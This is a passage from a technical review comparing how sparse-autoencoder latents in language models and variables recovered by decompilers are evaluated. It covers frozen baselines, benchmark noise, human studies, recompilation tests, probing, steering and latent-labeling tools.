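- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. The encoder trains as usual.
- **Frozen encoder:** each latent responds to a random direction in the activations. Training sets only its threshold and its dictionary direction.

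They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on four tests. Explained variance measured reconstruction. For interpretability, one language model described a latent from the passages that activated it most, and another used the description to judge which of 100 passages activated the latent. Probing measured how well the single most relevant latent could identify a concept, such as a text's language or sentiment. For causal editing, they replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

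The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time, on the language model Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

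The trained SAE scored 0.90 on interpretability and the soft-frozen one 0.88. TopK SAEs, which had recovered planted features best, showed the same pattern as the others on real activations.

Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. They compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline came close on all of them. For example, the frozen decoder was the best baseline on probing but did poorly on causal editing. Across two language models and several layers and designs, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

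The gaps are still much smaller than one would hope. Guessing scores 0.5 on the interpretability and probing tests. The best baseline achieved about 95% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing on interpretability and 87% on probing.

The baseline score for causal editing is less obvious. One frozen SAE, trained on Llama 3 8B, failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.5 on probing. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. This is probably because the editing score averages whether the intended fact changes and whether other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing still passes the second part. The test could therefore hardly have distinguished a good SAE from a useless one on that layer.

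### What the frozen SAEs could still learn

A defender of SAEs could reply that the baselines are far from random, because two of the three train the whole encoder. The interpretability and probing tests depend on when a latent is active, which is determined by the encoder, and not on its decoder direction. A frozen-decoder SAE can therefore learn a good detector for French text and score well, even though the detector's decoder direction is meaningless. Its result shows that these tests have a real weakness, since they don't check the dictionary directions, but it doesn't show that the SAE learned nothing from training.

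The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Suppose a latent starts at the random direction $r$, and a real feature lies along a perpendicular direction $f$. Training could move the latent to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

This direction has a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, so the constraint allows it. But its similarity to the feature is now 0.6, about 30 times the typical value for random directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the range of any latent, which rules out an exact match but not a partial one like this.

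They also tried stricter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, the same calculation limits similarity to a perpendicular feature to about 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but the editing score was still 0.68 and the probing score 0.64. Partial learning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result unless quite weak alignment is enough for these tests.

The frozen encoder can't learn new detectors, but it still scores 0.64 on probing because, among tens of thousands of random detectors, a few will happen to respond to something as broad as a text's language, and the test picks the best one for each concept. The interpretability test, which samples latents at random, was harder for this baseline, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

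Another possible reply is that groups of latents, not individual ones, represent features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by letting the probe use five latents. The trained SAE's score rose to 0.85 and the best baseline's to 0.80, so the gap widened but stayed modest. They add that researchers usually label and steer latents one at a time, so a dictionary whose latents made sense only in groups would not suit that use. They describe their results as criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE train all three baselines on the same data and report the gap on each test separately.

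### Noise in SAEBench

Several of these tests come from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE benchmarks. Chanin audited it in 2026, starting with the simplest question: does the same SAE get the same score twice? Chanin ran each test five times on one public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. If the scores have a standard deviation of $s$, two single scores must differ by about

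$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is reliable at the usual 95% level. The √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 is the standard statistical multiplier for an estimate from five runs.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
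| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues ran the probing test on five datasets and found a gap of 0.03 between trained and frozen SAEs. That gap would be too small to trust from one run of each, so they were right to average several.

Two tests had a worse problem than noise, since their scores could fall as the SAEs trained, as if an untrained SAE were better. Spurious correlation removal takes a classifier trained on biased data, such as biographies in which every doctor is male, removes the latents most associated with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents that matter most for one class, such as a profession, and checks that this harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers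 for other classes. When Chanin removed 500 latents, scores on both tests fell during training. With 10 latents, the bias-removal score still fell for two of the four SAEs in one comparison.

Chanin also checked the tests on SynthSAEBench, which has planted features. With 10 latents, the bias-removal test ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Probing did much better, but its scores reached a ceiling. With 16 latents to choose from, it was over 99% accurate for almost every trained SAE, even though the average similarity between their dictionaries and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

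Researchers mostly use benchmarks to choose between similar designs, and the collection did poorly at this. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three random seeds each. Only 7 of the 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those were basic measures of reconstruction. On several of the others, a different version scored best for each seed. A researcher who trained each version once could easily publish an improvement that was due to luck.

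Reconstruction is the easiest property of an SAE to measure reliably, but tests with planted features have shown that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. The most promising alternative in the audit was the probing test with 113 datasets, and Chanin suggests other tests could also improve by using more data. The audit of training and similar designs covered only one language model, so the results may differ for others.

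### Latents that dominate the activations

An average over latents can also hide problems, because some latents matter far more than others. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that SAE researchers have collected many measures without agreeing on what those measures should show overall. They propose that an SAE's latents should form a set of "atomic interpretable units". Ideally, units and concepts correspond one to one, the set covers all the concepts, no units are unused, and few units are active on any given input.

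They tested more than 600 SAEs and paid particular attention to dominance, a latent's average share of all latent activity on an input. In the typical SAE, the ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands, accounted for 7.8% of this activity.

To test whether a latent has a single meaning, Zhang and Wang gave a language model the latent's description and asked it to rank three passages with low, medium and high activation. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. The model succeeded 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and two of the seven SAE designs didn't show it, but it is a concern because researchers tracing a computation are most likely to encounter the dominant latents.

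Dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as near-duplicates if their dictionary directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average latent.

Some near-duplicate latents represent one direction in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessive words such as "his". They were active 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only 7 times together. Their dictionary directions had a similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations on other text raised the score of the same next word, "aim", by a similar amount. A decompiler can similarly print one source variable as two because the program uses it in two places. A researcher who studied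 only one of the latents would miss part of what the model does with that direction.

Dominance measures how active a latent is, not how much the model's output depends on it. A latent could account for much of the activity and still have little effect on the next word. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their criteria aren't enough to establish a causal role.

### Checks that each field could borrow

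Decompiler researchers have done more than activation decomposition researchers to address data leakage, by testing on unseen functions and separate binaries. Similar tests would be useful in automated labeling, which checks each latent's description on new passages. Web text often repeats across pages, so the same legal notice could appear in both the passages used to write a description and those used to test it, and a description that only quotes the notice would look accurate. Researchers could remove repeated passages, then reserve whole websites or types of document for the test. They could also report accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar sources separately, since the DIRTY replication shows how misleading a combined figure can be. This concern is only inferred from the comparison with decompilers, and the effect might be small. The risk is greater for models that learn to decompile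 networks from examples, because they train on correct answers, as DIRTY does.

SAE researchers have done more to measure noise than decompiler researchers have. The main results for VarBERT and TYGR give one figure for each setting, with no range across training runs. On separate binaries, VarBERT led DIRTY by 4.5 percentage points, but the results don't show how much that lead could shrink with another random seed. Training each system three times would take a lot of compute, but without some repetition, small differences between learned tools are weak evidence that one is better.

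Decompiler research could also adopt frozen baselines. The TRex evaluation already includes a trivial baseline that uses only each variable's size. For a learned tool such as TYGR, an apparently untried test would be to set the layers that pass information around the data-flow graph to random values, freeze them, and train only the final step that chooses a type. If accuracy barely changed, most of TYGR's score would come from simple clues such as a value's size rather than from what it had learned about data flow.

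Chanin's perfect SAE is the easiest check for decompiler researchers to borrow. They could feed the original debug information into their own scoring program as if a tool had recovered it. If the score were less than perfect, they would know that the matching or scoring was faulty before they compared real tools.

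## Whether recovered units help people and tools

Scores against an answer key measure how closely a tool's output matches the source code, not whether the output is useful. An analyst wants to understand or change a program, and a name that differs from the original may help just as much. Researchers in both fields have therefore tested recovered units on practical tasks.

### Reverse engineers with and without predicted names

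*A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether DIRTY's names and types help people understand decompiled code. The 40 participants were 30 students, 9 professionals and 1 unemployed person, all with some reverse engineering experience. Each read four functions of at most 50 lines and answered two questions about each, such as what value a variable would have at a given line. For each function, each participant was randomly assigned either plain Hex-Rays output or the same output with DIRTY's names and types.

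Neither correctness nor speed differed significantly. After allowing for differences between participants and questions, Yang and colleagues estimated that DIRTY changed the log-odds of a correct answer by −0.074, with a standard error of 0.227. The 95% range is

$$-0.074 \pm 1.96 \times 0.227 \approx -0.52 \text{ to } 0.37$$

If a participant had a 70% chance of answering a question correctly without DIRTY, this range corresponds to a chance between 58% and 77% with it. The range for time is from 7 seconds faster to 59 seconds slower per question. A large benefit on these tasks is therefore unlikely, but a modest benefit or harm is still possible.

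The average also hides large differences between functions. One function walks through a tree and calls another function at each node. Participants had to work out which argument was the tree, which was the function to call, and which held extra information. In simplified form, they saw one of these:

```
Plain Hex-Rays               With DIRTY
postorder(a1, a2, a3)        postorder(t, e, cmp)
v5 = a2(a3, a1)              ret = e(cmp, t)
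```

The last line of both versions shows that the second argument is the function to call. DIRTY had predicted a sensible name and type for a function, `cmp`, but attached them to the third argument. Almost everyone who saw the plain output answered correctly, while nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's version got it wrong. Those who got it right mostly said they had checked how the code used each argument. The others had relied on the names and types.

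In another function, DIRTY predicted a struct type called `array_t_0` where the source had `array`. The name was nearly right, but the layout had a field called `size` where there should have been a pointer to the array's contents. DIRTY also named a variable `ret` that the function never returned. On one question about this function, participants who answered correctly took over three and a half minutes longer with DIRTY's output than without it.

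DIRTY seemed to help with a function that joins two file paths, where it correctly described one argument as a text string. Participants strongly preferred its names overall, though not its types. Those who answered incorrectly tended to rate the types as more helpful than those who answered correctly did, so users' approval is a poor measure of whether a tool works.

Yang and colleagues also compared performance with several measures of how closely DIRTY's names matched the originals. Greater similarity usually went with slower answers, but this is weak evidence that better names do harm. The study used only four functions, so each measure had at most four values, and the functions with the most similar names may have been the hardest. Three of the measures had exactly the same correlation with time, which would happen if they ranked the four functions in the same order.

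The study didn't test a version with the programmers' original names, so it can't show whether DIRTY's mistakes were the problem or whether even perfect names would have made little difference in such short functions. Yang and colleagues found few other human studies of decompiled code. One evaluated deGPT, which uses a language model to rename variables, simplify the code and add comments, so the results can't isolate the effect of names.

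### Running the decompiled code

Researchers can also test decompiled code without human readers, by compiling it again and checking whether it still works. Raw decompiler output often fails at the first step because it lacks definitions or contains conflicting types. Cui, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PCodeTrans*, used a language model to repair Hex-Rays output one function at a time:

1. PCodeTrans collects the types, global variables and function declarations that the function needs, then compiles it. If compilation fails, the language model sees the compiler's error messages and has up to five attempts to fix the code.
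2. PCodeTrans starts the original program and overwrites the beginning of the old function in memory with a jump to the new one. The new function still uses the original program's data and calls its other functions.
3. PCodeTrans runs the program's own test suite. If a test fails, it looks for invalid memory accesses, then runs both versions in a debugger and compares their variables and paths at matching points. The language model has up to three attempts to correct the differences.

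The table shows the share of functions that compiled and passed the tests. Binutils is a collection of tools for working with compiled programs.

| Programs | Ghidra | Hex-Rays | PCodeTrans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreutils | 52.0% | 66.0% | 99.6% |
| Coreutils, stripped | 45.7% | 55.3% | 96.8% |
| Binutils | 42.3% | 78.6% | 99.9% |
| Binutils, stripped | 39.6% | 73.0% | 98.4% |

Every function passed in 81% of the coreutils programs, but in only 26% of the stripped versions, which contain 125 functions on average. Even in these programs, the new functions never replaced the whole program, because each one ran alone inside the original.

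The comparison also suggests that more readable code can be less faithful. SK2Decompile, which rewrites Hex-Rays output to look more like human-written code, passed for 24.6% of coreutils functions, while the original Hex-Rays output passed for 66.0%. Cui and colleagues gave SK2Decompile the same surrounding definitions, but no chance to repair its errors.

Some of the failures came from wrong types or variable boundaries. In one function, Hex-Rays had declared a signed byte as unsigned, so a test for whether it was below zero could never succeed, and the recompiled program skipped code that the original ran. In another, Hex-Rays had split a 28-byte buffer into a 24-byte array and a separate four-byte integer. A called function was supposed to fill the whole buffer, but the integer stayed at 0 when it should have been 16,893. Running the code can reveal mistakes in variable and type recovery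 that look harmless to someone reading it.

Code can pass the tests without having sensible variables, though. PCodeTrans fixed the sign error by adding a cast where the program checks the byte, but left the wrong declaration in place. It fixed the buffer by extending the array to 28 bytes and reading the last four as an integer. Both repairs work, but neither recovers what the programmer declared. A decompiler could even store all of a function's data in one large byte array, with a cast at every access, and the program would still run correctly. Recompilation also can't distinguish between the two source functions in each of Bosamiya and colleagues' pairs, because they compile to identical machine code.

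Passing the tests also doesn't prove that two functions always behave alike. The test suites run only some of the code, and a function that is never run can't cause a test to fail, even if it behaves differently from the original.

### Putting a reconstruction back into the network

For neural networks, the closest equivalent is to replace a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and run the rest of the network. Researchers developed this test independently, and the earlier figure for GPT-4 comes from it. A recompiled function can pass every test, but a reconstruction usually makes the network's predictions somewhat worse, so researchers have to decide how much decline is acceptable.

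A loss that is small on average can be larger on a particular task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained some classifiers to detect harmful requests from a language model's activations, and others to detect them from an SAE's reconstruction of those activations. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Using the reconstruction lowered the AUROC by only about 0.002 on requests like those in training, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar kinds of requests, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

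Good reconstruction doesn't show that the units are sensible either. A dictionary could contain two latents for every coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative. It would turn the activation (0.4, −0.8) into the latents (0.4, 0, 0, 0.8) and rebuild it perfectly, but explain nothing. This is the neural version of the large byte array. Sparsity penalties discourage such a dictionary, but Korznikov and colleagues' frozen baselines show that a sparse dictionary whose directions are close to random can also reconstruct fairly well.

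Researchers can avoid reconstruction errors when they edit a single latent. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set one latent to a chosen strength, rebuild the activation, and add back whatever the SAE had originally failed to reconstruct. If latent $j$ changes from $z_j$ to $\alpha$, the edited activation is

$$x' = (Dz' + q) + (x - Dz - q) = x + (\alpha - z_j)\,D_j$$

The rest of the reconstruction cancels out, so only one direction changes. PCodeTrans similarly replaces one function and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. A successful edit is evidence about the edited latent's direction, but not about the rest of the dictionary.

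Researchers could also borrow from PCodeTrans's debugger by running a network with and without the reconstruction and recording where the two runs first differ in a way that changes the answer. The comparison might show which missing information caused a failure, though this is only an idea taken from decompilation.

### Detecting concepts

Smith and colleagues chose detecting harmful requests as a practical task where SAEs might have an advantage. They mainly compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. A probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, and they expected a classifier that used only a few meaningful latents to generalize better. They trained on 4,046 requests and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, including unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

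The linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar requests, with an AUROC above 0.999. No single latent could separate even the training examples well. A classifier with about 20 latents did well on familiar data but worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests. Further training the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, partly because other groups had reported similar results.

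The experiment doesn't reveal what went wrong. The SAE may have missed the relevant concepts, or "harmful intent" may be a human category that doesn't reduce to a few concepts in the model. Smith and colleagues also came to doubt their original reasoning, since a latent can represent an accidental pattern as easily as a meaningful one.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* using 113 datasets, which makes it less likely that the single-task result came from a bad choice of task. They simulated a researcher who tries several classifiers, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then applies it to new data. If SAEs are useful, adding SAE classifiers to the options should improve the final result. With plenty of balanced data, the simulated researcher chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average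 performance fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, the researcher chose SAE classifiers for as many as 40 datasets, but performance still did not improve meaningfully.

SAE classifiers also often did worse than ordinary ones when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French. It was mostly responding to English words rather than to the concept it had seemed to represent.

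The strength of the baseline also mattered. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE classifiers that used every token in a text won 19.6% of the time against ordinary classifiers that used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary classifiers could also use every token. Testing only against the weaker classifiers would have made SAEs look much more useful than they were.

### Steering a model's answers

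Steering means changing a model's activations to influence what it writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to make two sizes of Gemma 2 include a given concept in their answers, using 500 concepts for each of four model layers. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scored 0. *AxBench* also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concepts in text.

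| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

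The last two rows help explain the poor results for SAEs. The concepts came from automatically generated labels for the latents, and Wu and colleagues note that such labels often describe particular words rather than broader ideas. Choosing latents with labeled examples nearly closed the gap in detection, so bad labels or badly matched latents probably caused much of it. Steering didn't improve at all, so a latent that responds to a concept doesn't necessarily make the model write about it.

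Jørgensen and Hansen's 2026 study is a partial rebuttal. They matched latents to the tags users put on posts in Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums, and kept at most the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, steering with these latents came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, though not to prompting. The comparison favors SAEs somewhat, because the method tests only concepts that already have a well-matched latent. The concepts may also have been easier than AxBench's, since prompting scored higher on them too. The results show that some latents steer well, but not that a researcher could find one for any given concept.

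Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products. A successful edit can confirm that a label describes a latent's effect, even if a prompt would have changed the answer more easily. VPD's hand edit was useful in the same way.

### Finding concepts that nobody was looking for

Linear probes and most of the better methods in AxBench need examples of a concept, so someone has to think of it first. SAEs don't need these examples, which is the best remaining argument for them. For example, Smith and colleagues used an SAE latent for question marks to discover that their harmless training examples included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. They corrected the data before comparing methods, so the linear probe also benefited from this discovery.

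Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, they used a latent for punctuation to find that the AI texts ended with a period more often. In CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or not, a latent for ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels that turned out to be doubtful. The combined votes of three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from 25% of the labels.

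However, the researchers later found the same problems without an SAE. They ran an ordinary classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. They also found the errors in CoLA's labels by listing the sentences on which an ordinary classifier disagreed with them. They still see some advantages in SAEs, which can separate several patterns at once and already have public tools for browsing latents. The researchers knew what to look for when they tried the simpler methods, so the results don't show which approach would have found the problems first.

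The post *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes continued work on more ambitious versions of SAEs as reasonable, but distinguishes this from believing that current SAEs are great. Smith and colleagues expect SAEs to remain useful for exploring mysterious failures.

### When a latent's explanation fails

Exploration depends on accurate labels. If a label is inaccurate, the language model that wrote it may have missed a pattern, or the latent may have no clear pattern to describe. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool to help researchers tell these cases apart. The tool shows example texts, explanations from three language models and several automatic scores for each latent.

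Three interpretability researchers used the tool to diagnose the 16,384 latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each spent about two hours and made 138 to 168 judgments by hand. A classifier trained on these judgments labeled the rest.

| Diagnosis | Share of latents, across the three researchers |
|---|---|
| Explained well | 45–51% |
| No clear pattern in the latent's activity | 43–46% |
| Explanation missed a pattern | 5–9% |
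| Two latents divided one concept arbitrarily | under 1% |

Most failures therefore seemed to come from the SAE, and better explanations would not fix them. The exact shares are unreliable because the classifier made most of the decisions. On 233 latents that Kim and colleagues had checked more carefully, the researchers' judgments had average F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's labels scored 0.23 to 0.29. The researchers' judgments still support the main conclusion, since all three found unclear latents more often than missed patterns. Some unclear latents might make sense if described by their effects on the output instead of the texts that activate them.

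The tool also revealed problems that can't be seen from a single explanation. One latent responded to words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own latent. Both explanations were accurate, and a researcher could see the arbitrary boundary only by comparing them.

One researcher usually read the summary of the explanations before the examples, and later had to reverse three judgments. The other two looked at the examples first and didn't have this problem. Three reversals are too few to prove much, but they resemble the mistakes of participants who trusted DIRTY's names without checking the code. Labeling tools could easily show the examples first.

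### Controlled studies with latents

Kim and colleagues chose detailed case studies because the task requires expert knowledge. The sessions had no comparison group, so they can't show whether people understand a network better with latents than without them. Interpretability researchers could test this with an experiment like Yang and colleagues', though the design below is an extrapolation from decompiler research.

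Participants could investigate a model with a known flaw, such as a classifier trained on data in which all the harmless examples are questions. The researchers would randomly give each participant labeled latents, the same latents without labels, or the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe. They would record who found the flaw and how long it took. Because participants wouldn't know about the flaw in advance, the experiment would also test the claim that SAEs help people find things they weren't looking for.

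Some participants could receive two latents with their labels swapped, to measure how often people notice a wrong label. Others could receive expert-checked labels, to separate the effect of bad labels from the effect of latents in general. Yang and colleagues had no equivalent condition.

The main obstacle is finding enough participants. Halving the uncertainty in Yang and colleagues' estimate would take about four times as many answers, or roughly 1,100, and few people have experience with SAEs. Language models could take the same tests at much lower cost. Their results would show whether latents help automated tools, but might not apply to people, who may make different mistakes.
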